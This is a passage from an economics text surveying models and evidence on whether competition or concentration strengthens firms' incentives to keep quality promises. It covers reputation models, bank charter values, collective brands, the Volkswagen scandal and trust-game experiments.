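Customers' ability to leave can improve quality even when it doesn't make suppliers work harder, because it removes bad suppliers. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, studied voters who can replace a politician with an unknown newcomer, and they note that the same reasoning applies to patients who change health-care providers. In their model, good politicians always work, and opportunists work only when it benefits them. When effort is burdensome or results are a poor guide to it, opportunists don't work all the time in any equilibrium. But voters eventually replace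 every opportunist they try and keep a good politician permanently.

When working takes little effort and results are informative, the threat of replacement can make even opportunists work in every period. But the same conditions also allow equilibria in which some opportunists keep shirking. In these, voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a better than average reputation, because they expect an opportunist with a good reputation to shirk more than a new one would. Kartik and colleagues therefore conclude that when incentives could work well, the outcome depends on which expectations prevail. Voters can only replace a politician with an unknown newcomer, whereas a diner in Hörner's market can move to a restaurant with a perfect record.

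### Why two firms can be enough

Hörner compares a monopoly with a market of very many firms, which leaves open how many rivals a firm must have for the threat of exit to work. Rob and Sekiguchi (2004), in *Reputation and Turnover*, showed that one can be enough. In their model, two identical firms decide privately how much to invest in quality. The quality customers get depends on the investment and on luck, and everybody sees it afterwards. At any time, customers believe that one firm is investing and the other is not. They keep believing this as long as the favoured firm's quality stays above a threshold, called the tolerance level. If it falls below, they start to believe that the rival is investing instead.

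These beliefs turn out to be correct. The favourite invests because it would lose its position after a bad result. The other firm invests nothing because, whatever its own quality, it can regain customers' favour only when the favourite has a bad result. When that happens, the two firms change places and the new favourite starts investing.

In one numerical example, both firms always have some customers, but the favourite sells more and charges a higher price. When δ is 0.9, the favourite invests 1.10 and earns 53.4 per period, while the other firm earns 39.7. The favourite has a 6 percent chance of disappointing customers in any period, so the firms change places about once every 16 periods. When δ is 0.95, future profits matter more to the favourite, so it invests 1.34 and the firms change places about once every 21 periods. The threat of customers leaving gives the favourite a reason to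 invest, even though a firm that falls out of favour earns about three quarters as much as the favourite.

The firms in this model differ in their actions but not in their ability, so customers have no hidden talent to learn about and Holmstrom's problem does not arise. Customers could in principle discipline a single firm too, by expecting poor quality from it for a while after each lapse. With two firms, customers avoid that period of poor quality because at least one firm is always investing. The model therefore shows that two firms can be enough for customers to enforce good quality, but it does not rule out disciplining a monopolist.

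Stricter customers may get better or worse quality. Raising the tolerance level, which makes customers stricter, can make a little extra investment more likely to save the favourite's position, which encourages it to invest. However, the favourite also loses its position sooner on average, so the position is worth less, which discourages investment. Which effect is larger depends on the pattern of luck. In the example with δ at 0.9, lowering the tolerance level from −1 to −2 reduces the favourite's investment from 1.10 to 0.77. But with other patterns of luck, including the bell curve, very patient firms invest less when customers become stricter.

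Having two firms does not guarantee good quality, however. There is always an equilibrium in which customers expect neither firm to invest and neither does. Even in the better equilibria, only one firm invests at a time. Rob and Sekiguchi found that customers could not get both to invest by comparing the two firms' results instead of watching only the favourite's. They also assume that the firms do not collude on prices or output, although collusion is usually easier between two firms than among many.

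The favourite may also invest too little. In an earlier version of the model, in *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (2001), Rob and Sekiguchi assumed that all customers buy from one firm at a time. They found that when the effect of luck grows in proportion to the investment, quality stays below the efficient level under fairly mild conditions, however patient the firms are. In the later version, patient firms can sometimes reach the best outcome possible with only one of them investing, and this tends to be easier when luck matters less.

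Rob and Sekiguchi cite Richard Ippolito's finding that investors move their money out of mutual funds that perform poorly compared with others. This supports their assumption that customers leave, but it does not show that fund managers try harder as a result.

More than two sellers may still be better than two. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) studied markets such as health care and procurement, where prices are often fixed and buyers get a rough indication of quality before they choose. A single seller will skimp if buyers always accept its offer, so buyers have to refuse whenever the indication is poor, even though the product is acceptable. With more sellers, skimping is riskier because an inferior product is less likely to look like the best one. Buyers can then be less suspicious, and fewer deals fall through. With enough sellers, quality improves too.

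The first few rivals can create most of the competitive pressure on sellers. In one family of examples in Wolitzky's paper, when buyers always take the best-looking offer, the pressure is 1 − 1/n of its maximum, where n is the number of sellers. It is zero with one seller, half the maximum with two and 80 percent with five. But if buyers' indications of quality are too unreliable, even the maximum pressure is too weak, and buyers will not trust any seller, however many there are.

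## Why a moderate number of rivals can work best

More rivals reduce the profit a trusted firm would lose along with its reputation, as in Kranton's model, but they also give disappointed customers better alternatives, as in Hörner's. A market could therefore have either too many or too few firms to keep them honest. Bar-Isaac built a small model in which both problems can occur. Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, reached a similar result through a different mechanism, in which firms avoid competing on price.

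### Three profits that fall at different rates

In Bar-Isaac's model, one firm has n rivals that always produce high quality. The firm can produce high quality at a cost of c per unit, or low quality at no cost. All the firms choose how much to produce, and prices then depend on those quantities and on the quality buyers expect. At the end of the period, everyone learns which quality the firm produced. If it was low, they expect low quality from the firm forever.

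The firm earns π_h per period if it is honest, π_d in the period when it cheats, and π_l once it has a bad name. The gain from cheating, G, is therefore π_d − π_h, and the reputation at stake is (π_h − π_l)/(1 − δ). With d equal to 1, the firm can credibly promise high quality if

Δ = (π_h − δπ_l)/(1 − δ) − π_d > 0.

The three profits are

π_h = h²(1 − c)² / [2(2 + σn)²]

π_d = h²(2 + σcn)² / [8(2 + σn)²]

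π_l = ½ × [(2l + σl(n − 1) − σh(1 − c)n) / ((2 + σn)(2 − σ))]²

where h and l measure high and low quality, and σ is the substitutability of the firms' products. If the numerator in π_l is negative, the firm with a bad name sells nothing and π_l is zero.

In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, h is 0.8, l is 0.77, c is 0.02, σ is 0.5 and δ is 0.51. The profits are small fractions, so the table shows them multiplied by a million, as dollar amounts.

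| Rivals | Honest profit | Profit when cheating | Profit with a bad name | Gain from cheating | Future loss, in today's money | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $76,832 | $80,000 | $74,112 | $3,168 | $2,830 | −$338 |
| 1 | $49,172 | $51,713 | $46,859 | $2,541 | $2,408 | −$133 |
| 3 | $25,088 | $26,912 | $23,328 | $1,824 | $1,832 | +$8 |
| 5 | $15,177 | $16,602 | $13,766 | $1,426 | $1,469 | +$43 |
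| 10 | $6,272 | $7,200 | $5,339 | $928 | $971 | +$43 |
| 30 | $1,063 | $1,464 | $687 | $401 | $392 | −$9 |

In the original units, Δ is about −0.0003 with no rivals, +0.00004 with five and −0.00001 with thirty. Bar-Isaac reports that the firm can commit to high quality only with 3 to 23 rivals, although the formulas give an upper limit of 25.

The monopolist cheats because a bad reputation costs it less than 4 percent of its profit. With five rivals, the gain from cheating falls by 55 percent, since a smaller firm saves on fewer units, but the future loss falls by only 48 percent. Customers who distrust the firm can now buy good products from rivals, so a bad reputation costs it 9 percent of its profit. Kranton's model has no such lower limit on the number of rivals because a firm caught cheating in that model earns nothing afterwards, even if it has little competition.

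As the number of rivals rises from five to thirty, the future loss from cheating falls slightly faster than the gain. Competition shrinks an honest firm's margin towards zero, but it never pushes the price below the rivals' cost of making a good product. A firm that cheats avoids that cost, so it can still profit at that price. Even with an unlimited number of rivals, it would make $32 in the period it cheated, while an honest firm would make nothing.

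### How much the example depends on its numbers

These margins are thin. Δ peaks at about $49, with seven rivals, where the honest firm earns about $10,160 a period. If δ were 0.49 instead of 0.51, the firm would cheat however many rivals it had. If δ were 0.54, even a monopolist would be honest, and a firm would cheat only if it had 50 or more rivals. At 0.9, the value in the paint and umbrella examples, the firm would keep its promise with any number of rivals up to 419.

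A δ of 0.51 is also low. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it means that buyers take nearly 14 years to discover low quality. The example therefore describes a firm that is nearly indifferent between honesty and cheating, so a small change in competition can alter its choice. It doesn't suggest that three rivals are better than none in most markets.

A moderate level of competition isn't always best in the model, either. In another of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm has five rivals throughout, and competition increases because their products become more alike. The firm can commit when the products are unrelated (σ = 0), but not when σ is between 0.1 and 0.6. It can commit again at 0.7 and 0.8, but not at 0.9. In general, he concludes only that more competition can either help or hurt.

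A firm might want another competitor. Bar-Isaac gives an example in which a firm with three rivals cannot make a credible promise but a firm with four can, and earns about 3 percent more as a result. He suggests that a consulting firm might encourage some partners to set up on their own, or a company might license its specialist knowledge. The example works only if δ lies between 0.4296 and 0.4302, so it shows that the incentive is possible but gives little reason to expect it often.

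### When the rivals can cheat too

The analysis so far assumes that rivals always produce high quality, which makes them an unusually good alternative for disappointed customers. In an appendix, Bar-Isaac lets every firm choose its quality and asks when they can all promise high quality at once.

The answer depends on what happens after one firm cheats. The punishment is harshest if all the others stay honest, because customers then have the best alternatives. If Δ is negative even under this punishment, the firms cannot all be honest. But the others may not have enough reason to stay honest. The only punishment certain to be available is for everyone to expect low quality from every firm from then on, and this is much milder. In the example with five rivals, a cheat would earn $14,640 a period under the milder punishment instead of $13,766. Its future loss would fall from $1,469 to $559,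 far below the $1,426 it gains by cheating.

With these values, the milder punishment fails however many rivals each firm has. The firms therefore cannot all be honest when each has fewer than 3 rivals or more than 25. The appendix does not establish whether they can all be honest when each has 3 to 25.

Bar-Isaac proves that competition can have a mixed effect when all firms choose whether to be honest, but only after adding a fixed benefit from honesty, such as pride in good work or a better name for the firm's other products. In his example, all firms can be honest if each has up to 8 rivals or at least 60, but not if each has between 15 and 53, so a moderate number of rivals is the worst case. With 60 rivals, the fixed benefit is more than five times what a firm earns from honest sales in a period, so it provides most of the incentive that future sales would otherwise have to provide.

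### Tacit collusion as a second punishment

The firms in Bar-Isaac's model never collude, which he acknowledges may be a serious omission. Dana and Fong's model centers on tacit collusion, an unspoken understanding among firms that nobody will undercut the others. An oligopolist, one of a few firms in a market, risks losing both its reputation and the high prices that tacit collusion supports if it cheats its customers. A monopolist has no such understanding to lose, and firms in a competitive market earn no collusive profit.

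Monte, Riahi and Robalino (2019), in *Collusion and turnover in experience goods markets*, describe the punishment, in which all the firms stop making an effort and price at cost after any instance of low quality. They report that the range of discount factors that can support high quality is widest with two firms.

The umbrella example, in which a good umbrella costs a firm $10 and a bad one costs $6, can illustrate why. Suppose that 1,000 buyers value a good umbrella at $20 and a bad one at $15, and that colluding firms charge $20 and share the buyers equally. A firm can cheat quietly by selling its own customers bad umbrellas at $20, or it can cut its price to try to take the whole market. A price cut would start a price war that destroys the firm's future profits, so buyers would expect the firm to sell bad umbrellas, and it would have to charge just under $15. The table shows which option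 is more profitable in each case.

| Firms | Honest profit per firm, per year | Profit in the year of cheating | Yearly profit afterwards | Lowest δ at which firms are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $9,000 | 0.80 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | $3,333 | $9,000 | $0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $9,000 | $0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $9,000 | $0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $0 | 0.89 |

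A monopolist that loses its reputation can still sell bad umbrellas at $15 because nobody undercuts it, whereas two firms that fall into a price war earn nothing. But as the number of firms grows, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect, while the profit from taking the whole market stays the same. If δ is 0.75, markets of two, three or four firms supply good umbrellas, but a monopolist or a group of five does not. A lower collusive price would make undercutting less tempting, and markets of up to 16 firms could then supply good umbrellas.

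The monopolist in this example has a weak reason to be honest because it can sell bad umbrellas at a profit, like the paint company whose customers had to have paint. If bad umbrellas were worth no more than $6 to buyers, a monopolist would be honest at any δ above about 0.29, and adding a second firm would not help.

Dana and Fong found the same inverted U, with quality highest at an intermediate number of firms, in several generalizations of their model. But the result requires that low quality always means a firm has cheated. Monte and colleagues point out that if careful firms sometimes produce bad results by accident, a price war is certain to break out eventually and end high quality for good. Firms also might not carry out the threat of a price war, because it punishes the honest firms along with the cheat, and all of them would gain by agreeing to overlook the offense.

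Monte and colleagues describe a form of collusion that can work even though careful firms sometimes fail. Two firms take turns serving the whole market, and customers switch when the active firm has failed too often. The waiting firm doesn't cut its price to win them back early, because that would start a price war. In one of their examples, careful work succeeds three times in four and careless work one time in four. A success is worth 1 to buyers, and suppose care costs the firm 0.35 per period. A monopolist never takes care, because buyers would have to penalize its failures, leaving it an average profit of at most 0.225, while careless work earns it 0.25. With two firms, the business that one loses passes to the other, which also takes care, so together they earn 0.40 every period. If δ is 0.94 or more, the fear of losing its turn after a single failure is enough to keep the active firm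 careful.

The two firms in Rob and Sekiguchi's model also change places after bad results, but they compete on price or output. In the collusive version, the active firm charges 0.75, which is what careful work is worth to buyers on average, so buyers gain nothing from the better quality.

### What this means for antitrust

Tacit collusion is already difficult for antitrust authorities to deal with. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets in which firms can earn collusive profits without communicating, which leaves courts no conversation to examine. Dana and Fong's result makes this harder, because breaking up collusion might lower quality as well as prices. A merger could also raise quality. In the umbrella example with δ at 0.75, reducing five firms to four makes good umbrellas possible. The same reasoning counts against a merger of the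 last two firms, since it removes the threat of a price war.

Better quality does not necessarily make buyers better off. In the umbrella example, the number of firms matters only when δ is below 0.8. Firms then need a price above $11 to have enough reason to make good umbrellas, so buyers gain less than $9 on each one. If the firms competed and openly sold bad umbrellas at their cost of $6, buyers would gain $9. An authority concerned only with these buyers would prefer competition and bad umbrellas. It might decide differently if poor quality also harmed people who had not bought the product.

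Antitrust authorities also have to consider which firms would enter or leave the market. Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Cheating*, notes that Kranton, Bar-Isaac, and Dana and Fong all take the number of firms as given. In Vanin's own model, firms decide whether to enter and then choose a lasting level of quality, for example by hiring skilled or unskilled staff. Some choose low quality, charge the same introductory price as the good firms, and leave when customers find out. The good firms stay and compete for repeat business.

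When products are closer substitutes, average quality at the start is lower. Tougher competition hurts good firms more than cheats, because good firms face it both before and after customers learn which firms are good, while cheats face it only before. But Vanin found no clear relationship between the number of firms and average quality. Each new firm of one kind makes the other kind relatively more profitable, so a market with more firms can have a larger or smaller share of cheats.

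## Whether large firms have more reputation to lose

A dominant firm usually has a large future profit, V_G, but the gain from cheating often grows with size too, and the firm may keep much of its profit after a scandal. This weakens another argument for concentration, that a well-known firm with millions of customers should take more care to keep its promises because it appears to have far more to lose from a scandal than a little-known one.

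### When size cancels out

When an umbrella sells for $10.44, a firm that cheats saves $4 per customer this year and gives up future profit worth $4 per customer today. A firm with 1,000 customers would therefore gain and lose $4,000 by cheating, while a firm with a million customers would gain and lose $4 million. The larger firm has a thousand times as much reputation at stake, but also a thousand times as much to gain by cheating.

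In general, let q be the number of customers, s the saving on each one, and v the reputation at stake per customer. The firm keeps its promise if

q × s ≤ d × δ × q × v.

The q on each side cancels, so size makes no difference.

A firm's size affects its reason to keep a promise when keeping it costs the same however much the firm sells. Suppose two umbrella makers promise to test their designs in a wind tunnel, which costs $95,000 a year. Each earns $1 an umbrella before paying for the tests and would lose all its customers if they found out it had skipped the tests. A firm with 100,000 customers has $5,000 a year left after testing. That future profit is worth $45,000 today, less than the $95,000 it would save by skipping the tests for a year. A firm with 200,000 customers has $105,000 a year left, worth $945,000 today, so it runs the tests.

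Many promises involve both kinds of cost. An AI developer can test a model once no matter how many people will use it, which favors large developers. If a developer also promises to hold back a model that fails, the delay costs more when more customers are waiting to pay for the model.

### How much of a brand a scandal can destroy

Even when the cost of keeping a promise is fixed, a large firm has a stronger reason than a small one to keep it only if a scandal would cost the large firm more. The illustrative figures below assume that a scandal always follows cheating, that customers who leave never return, and that δ is 0.9.

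| | Smaller firm | Dominant firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 million | 2 million |
| Yearly profit per customer | $10 | $20 |
| Total yearly profit | $10 million | $40 million |
| Customers who leave after a scandal | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly profit lost | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| Reputation at stake, in today's money | $9 million | $7.2 million |

The dominant firm earns four times as much as the smaller firm but has less to lose. If skipping a testing programme saved either firm $8 million, only the smaller firm would run the tests. If cheating instead saved $4 per customer, the dominant firm would gain $8 million and the smaller one only $4 million, so their incentives would differ even more.

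If the dominant firm also lost 10 percent of its customers, it would lose $36 million. If it lost 2.5 percent, its loss would equal the other firm's. The brand-value argument therefore depends on how customers respond, and a firm's profits can be a misleading guide to that. A firm may earn $20 per customer because people think its product is better, and a scandal could then drive many of them away. It may also earn that much because its customers have nowhere else to go, like those of the paint monopolist.

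Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* describes a market in which a monopolist's higher profit gives it no advantage in promising quality. Suppose again that buyers value a good umbrella at $20 and a bad one at $15. Competing firms need to charge $10.44 to stay honest, but a monopolist needs to charge $19.44 because it could still earn $9 on each bad umbrella after cheating. Buyers will pay either price, so both kinds of market can supply good umbrellas.

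If buyers instead value a good umbrella at only $19, they will not pay the monopolist $19.44. Competing firms can still offer good umbrellas at $10.44, but a buyer gains only $8.56 from one, compared with $9 from a bad umbrella sold at its cost of $6. As a result, nobody sells good umbrellas in either market. Rasmusen proved that, for a single product, high quality is possible under monopoly exactly when it is possible under competition. The proof assumes, as Klein and Leffler did, that buyers distrust any competing firm that cuts its price. If Kranton is right that buyers would sometimes trust such a firm, competition could still undermine quality where a monopoly would not.

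### One name on many products

A large firm often sells many products, which can give it more to lose. Klein and Leffler remarked that if buyers respond to one bad product from a diversified firm by buying less of everything it sells, the firm's whole business helps guarantee each product. Rasmusen found that this gives a firm an advantage only if it has a monopoly on at least one product.

For example, when the umbrella monopolist charges $20, honest sales to one customer are worth $100, counting this year's. Cheating would bring in $14 this year and $9 a year afterwards, worth $95 in all. Honesty is therefore worth $5 more to the firm than cheating, and it can use this spare incentive to back a promise about something else.

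Suppose the umbrella monopolist starts selling raincoats, which many other firms also sell. Nobody would knowingly buy a bad raincoat. Raincoats cost the same to make as umbrellas, so a firm that sells only raincoats must also charge $10.44 for buyers to believe they are good. If the monopolist has two raincoat customers for every umbrella customer, and buyers who get a bad raincoat would also stop trusting its umbrellas, it needs to charge only $10.17 for a raincoat. It can then undercut the other firms and take over the raincoat market without lowering its umbrella price.

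Firms without a monopoly can't use a high price on one product to back the quality of another, because competition keeps their prices only just high enough to make honesty worthwhile. If one of them charged more for umbrellas to back cheaper raincoats, a rival would take its umbrella customers.

Buyers gain little if the monopolist charges just under $10.44 for raincoats. If a second firm with a monopoly elsewhere also enters, the two compete until the price falls to the lowest level at which buyers can still believe the less trustworthy firm. In this model, buyers therefore do best when firms that each dominate some other market compete with each other.

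Buyers sometimes judge one of a firm's products by another. Rasmusen cites Swaminathan, Fox and Reddy (2001), who used supermarket scanner data to follow a food company that put its established brand name on a new product. The new product failed, and existing customers then bought less of the parent brand.

But a wide range of products can make it easier to cheat a little. As Rasmusen explains, Cai and Obara (2006) modeled customers who judge a firm by its average quality across all its products. A larger firm gives them more results to judge, so luck matters less, but it is also more tempted to cut quality in a few of its markets, because these make up a small part of its sales. A chain of 100 restaurants can use cheap ingredients in five of them and barely change the average meal, which the owner of a single restaurant cannot do.

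### Why a well-regarded firm may try harder

A firm with a good reputation might also be more careful because customers expect more of it. Cabral (2012), in *Living Up To Expectations*, assumes that customers punish a disappointment more than they reward a pleasant surprise. In his numerical model, a firm's reputation is the quality that customers expect. If the product turns out worse than expected, the reputation falls at once to the quality they received, but if it turns out better, the reputation rises only part of the way.

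Suppose a firm's reputation falls all the way to the quality it delivers but rises only a fifth of the way. A firm with a reputation of 140 that delivers a quality of 120 loses 20 points of reputation, while a firm with a reputation of 80 that delivers the same quality gains only 8. One more point of quality would have saved the first firm a full point of reputation but gained the second only a fifth of a point. Revenue is proportional to reputation, so the firm with the better reputation has more reason to make an effort.

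Cabral proved this only for firms with very low reputations whose customers hardly reward pleasant surprises, but his simulations gave the same result over a wide range of values. He then fitted the model to the ratio of PepsiCo's earnings per share to Coca-Cola's. He estimated that incentives of this kind explain 72 percent of the correlation between the two companies' relative performance in one year and their relative performance five years earlier. But the data include no measure of effort, so the exercise shows how large the effect could be without establishing that the better-regarded company tried harder.

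Cabral reports that in his earlier research with Ali Hortaçsu, eBay sellers who had received their first negative rating got further ones 25 percent more quickly. Their tests suggested that sellers, not buyers, had changed their behavior. We would expect this if sellers took less care once they had less reputation to protect.

Cabral also discusses Schlitz, an American beer brand. In 1976 the company changed the preservative in its beer without much testing. Green flakes appeared in some of the beer, and the company put off a recall for months. Its market share fell steadily, and so did its share of the industry's advertising, as the model would predict. But Avi Goldfarb, who wrote the history of Schlitz that Cabral uses, attributes the decline mainly to the rapid growth of a rival brand, Miller. Schlitz was still one of the country's leading beers when it changed the preservative, so having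 a valuable name to lose did not prevent the mistake.

Cabral concludes almost the opposite of Hörner, whose trusted monopolist slacks because its customers blame a bad meal on luck. The difference comes from how often good firms fail. In one example Cabral uses to justify his assumption, a good firm's product always works, so a single failure proves that the firm is not good. In Hörner's example, even careful cooks serve a bad meal 30 percent of the time. A trusted firm should therefore be more careful when its customers consider failure inexcusable than when they consider it normal.

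Reputation is also different from size, since a small restaurant can have an excellent reputation and a dominant telephone company can have a terrible one. Cabral's model supports the argument for concentration only where the largest firms also have the best reputations.

### Evidence from banks

Economists have studied banks to test the idea that firms with more to lose take more care. A bank's charter value, or franchise value, is the value of its right to keep earning profits as a bank, which its owners lose if the bank fails. Suppose a bank can make risky loans that would add $5 million to its expected profit but give it a 10 percent chance of failing. If its charter is worth $100 million, the risk of losing it costs the bank $10 million on average, so it should refuse to make the loans. If competition has reduced the charter's value to $30 million, that risk costs only $3 million, and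 the loans become attractive.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) uses this reasoning to explain why serious problems with American deposit insurance began only in the early 1980s. The insurance charged banks the same rate however much risk they took, which encouraged them to take more, yet it worked well for most of its first fifty years. Keeley argued that competition had reduced charter values, so banks took on riskier assets and held less capital to absorb losses. In the 1988 working paper, he tested this with data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. Their average charter value, measured by comparing the market value of their assets with the book value, fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s.

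This timing fits his explanation, but much else changed in banking over those years. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) called the evidence on competition and risk "mixed" and showed why concentration could make banks riskier. Banks with little competition can charge more for loans. Higher interest rates drive away cautious borrowers and encourage those who remain to try riskier projects, since a safe project may not earn enough to pay the interest. The bank's charter is then worth more, but its borrowers are more likely to default. In a later test, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no evidence of a trade-off between competition and stability.

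To separate the effect of competition from other changes, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, compared banks in the same state and year that faced different amounts of new competition. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They lifted these bans at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, often admitting banks from some states before others. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in the north because they were closer to Arizona.

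In a study of 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, when a company moved from the 25th percentile of competition to the 75th, the volatility of its share price rose by about 50 percent, and so did its expected loss on its worst trading days. Competition also reduced profits and charter values, and it led banks to lend more to new customers, whom they knew less well. This supports Keeley's explanation, although thinner profits could make a bank's shares more volatile even if its loans were no riskier.

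Jiang and colleagues note a contrary result from Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), who also studied the removal of the state bans and found that banks had fewer bad loans afterwards. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability, and on their data and methods.

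Jayaratne and Strahan also found that lifting the bans made banking more concentrated, even though it increased competition. A researcher who measures competition by concentration could therefore get the effect of these reforms backwards. Banks also differ from the other firms in this section because their owners lose the charter when the bank fails, whether or not any customer has noticed that it was taking risks. The studies by Keeley and by Jiang and colleagues support the idea that firms take less care when they have less future profit to lose, but they provide little evidence on whether customers would detect and punish a broken promise.

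### When firms share one reputation

A firm's own name gives it no reason to be careful if buyers do not know which firm made the product. Shoppers can see that a cheese is French brie but not which farm it came from, and tomatoes from different growers may go through the same washing plant before sale. Such firms share a collective reputation. If one of ten equal firms cheats, it bears about a tenth of the damage to the industry's name and its rivals bear the rest.

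McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, modeled firms that choose both how much to produce and how good to make it. Buyers know only the average quality of the whole industry. If one of n equal firms raises its quality by one point, the average rises by only 1/n of a point. Each firm therefore improves its product until

(1/n) × (the price buyers would add for one more point of average quality) = the cost of one more point.

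For example, suppose that buyers will pay $1 more per extra point of average quality, and that raising quality from zero to k points costs k²/20 dollars per unit. The last point then costs about k/10 dollars, and in a market with n firms, each chooses a quality of 10/n. A single firm chooses 10 points, two firms choose 5 each, and ten firms choose 1 each. Ten points is also the best level for society, because the last point then costs about $1, which is what it is worth to buyers.

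When firms of different sizes share a reputation, each bears a share of any damage to it equal to its share of sales. A firm with 70 percent of the market therefore bears 70 percent of the harm it does. The average of these shares, weighted by sales, is the HHI divided by 10,000. In the Justice Department's example of four firms with an HHI of 2,600, the average is 26 percent. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it is 52 percent. The HHI thus directly measures the incentive to protect a shared reputation, which it does not do when each firm has its own.

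A monopoly may still be bad for buyers, because it produces too little and charges too much. McQuade and colleagues think a second firm would probably benefit society, since the gain from greater output would likely outweigh the loss of quality. But as more firms enter, falling quality can eventually make society worse off.

Better labels can raise quality without reducing the number of firms. Suppose labels show which of five regions each product came from, and each region has two of the ten firms. Each firm now shares a regional name with only one other, so in the example above its quality rises from 1 point to 5. If every product carried its maker's name, quality would be 10 points with any number of firms. McQuade and colleagues found that finer labels increased every firm's profit and left buyers better off. By the same logic, a country with many exporters ships worse goods at lower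 prices than a country with few, unless it sets a minimum quality standard.

When growers of Michigan tart cherries wanted to set a minimum quality standard, the U.S. Department of Justice objected that the board in charge could use it to restrict supply. McQuade and colleagues showed that the objection would be right if buyers didn't care about quality, but that a moderate standard can raise both quality and output when buyers do care and can't tell one grower's cherries from another's.

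Sharing a name does not always lower quality, because a small producer may sell too little on its own for buyers to learn anything about it. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) models producers who can share a brand while making their own decisions. In the model, a larger brand gives buyers more results to judge by but also gives each member more opportunity to rely on the others' quality.

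The table applies their model to a product worth $100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Investing raises a capable producer's chance of making a good one from 50 to 95 percent, while other producers stay at 50 percent whatever they do. One producer in five is capable, each brand contains only one kind of producer, and buyers know how many good products the brand made in the previous period. Each figure is the most a capable producer would invest per unit.

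| Producers under one name | If all must invest or none does | If each decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 |
| 2 | $13 | $8 |
| 4 | $25 | $11 |
| 10 | $39 | $5 |

The middle column also describes a single large firm that sets one policy for all its output. Buyers can judge a larger firm more accurately, so its incentive per unit grows with its size. The loss grows faster than the saving, whereas for the umbrella makers the two grew at the same rate. Size can help, then, because buyers judge the firm more accurately as well as because news spreads faster among its customers. When the producers decide separately, the benefit of better information is greatest at about four members, and with ten members each has less reason to invest than if it sold under its own name.

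Fishman and colleagues cite a study of Italian wine by Castriota and Delmastro (2008) that fits this pattern. Shared wine brands had better reputations when they covered more bottles and worse reputations when they covered more producers. However, a good reputation may itself lead a brand to sell more bottles. It might also attract more producers, which would tend to produce the opposite of the second result.

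### When one company's scandal hurts its rivals

Even firms with well-known names can share part of a reputation. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. Drivers could not have noticed the fraud, since they cannot see how much nitrogen oxide a car emits. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) measured how the scandal affected the other German car makers.

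One study compared how sales changed at different car makers after the Volkswagen scandal and estimated how much buyers valued each maker's vehicles. The scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent, even though buyers could easily tell these cars from Volkswagens.

Such a spillover weakens a firm's incentive to be honest in two ways. The firm that cheats does not bear its rivals' losses, as in the model by McQuade and colleagues, and its own customers have fewer attractive alternatives because they trust some of its rivals less. If buyers had still trusted other German cars and switched to them from Volkswagen, those rivals would have gained and Volkswagen would have lost more. Firms in a market with fewer competitors should therefore take more care when a scandal would damage the whole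 industry, but this advantage disappears when customers can identify the guilty firm and switch to an innocent one.

Spillovers also give rivals a reason to police one another. In the model by Fishman and colleagues, when a brand can check whether its members invest and expel those that do not, members are no longer tempted to rely on one another's investment, and each has more reason to invest as the brand grows. A few large firms may police one another more readily than many small ones, because each has fewer rivals to watch and would bear more of the damage from a scandal. But a firm loses little from being expelled if customers cannot tell that it has gone.

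## Experiments and industry studies where buyers suffer from poor quality

Many of the differences between these models are in how buyers behave. Kranton's buyers accept a low price that Klein and Leffler's would distrust, and Hörner's leave a firm after one disappointment. Economists have studied how real people behave in small laboratory markets, where researchers can control what buyers know and whether buyers can change sellers. They have also studied hospitals and airlines that faced different amounts of competition. Poor quality hurts the buyer in all these markets, so buyers have good reason to punish it.

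### Letting buyers choose their seller

Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, studied reputation using a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then reward that trust or profit by abusing it. When the trusted players were anonymous, they cheated and the others did not trust them. When they were identifiable and could earn a reputation, efficiency quadrupled, but only to a third of the best possible level. Showing everyone their complete records had no further effect. But when players could choose whom to deal with, even a little information almost completely eliminated the cheating and distrust.

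If we think of the players as buyers and sellers, being able to choose among sellers let buyers punish one who cheated while losing little themselves, as in Hörner's model. They only had to remember how each seller had treated them personally.

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) suggest in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* that gratitude explains part of the improvement. Sellers in these games earn something as soon as a buyer picks them, and may want to return the favor. In one version, sellers received this basic payment even if no buyer picked them. Sellers with many customers then cheated more often than those with few, whereas in the standard versions they cheated less often.

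### Free and fixed prices in the laboratory

Sellers in that experiment could not compete on price. *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007) added prices in an experiment with 288 participants, mostly students, at the University of Erfurt in Germany. The 36 groups each had four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 30 periods and could always see every seller's full record. In half the groups, buyers chose their seller. In the other half, which represented monopoly, a computer randomly assigned each buyer a seller, and a buyer who distrusted that seller could not go to another. In half of each kind of market, sellers set their own prices between 40 and 85 points, while in the rest the experimenters fixed the price at 55.

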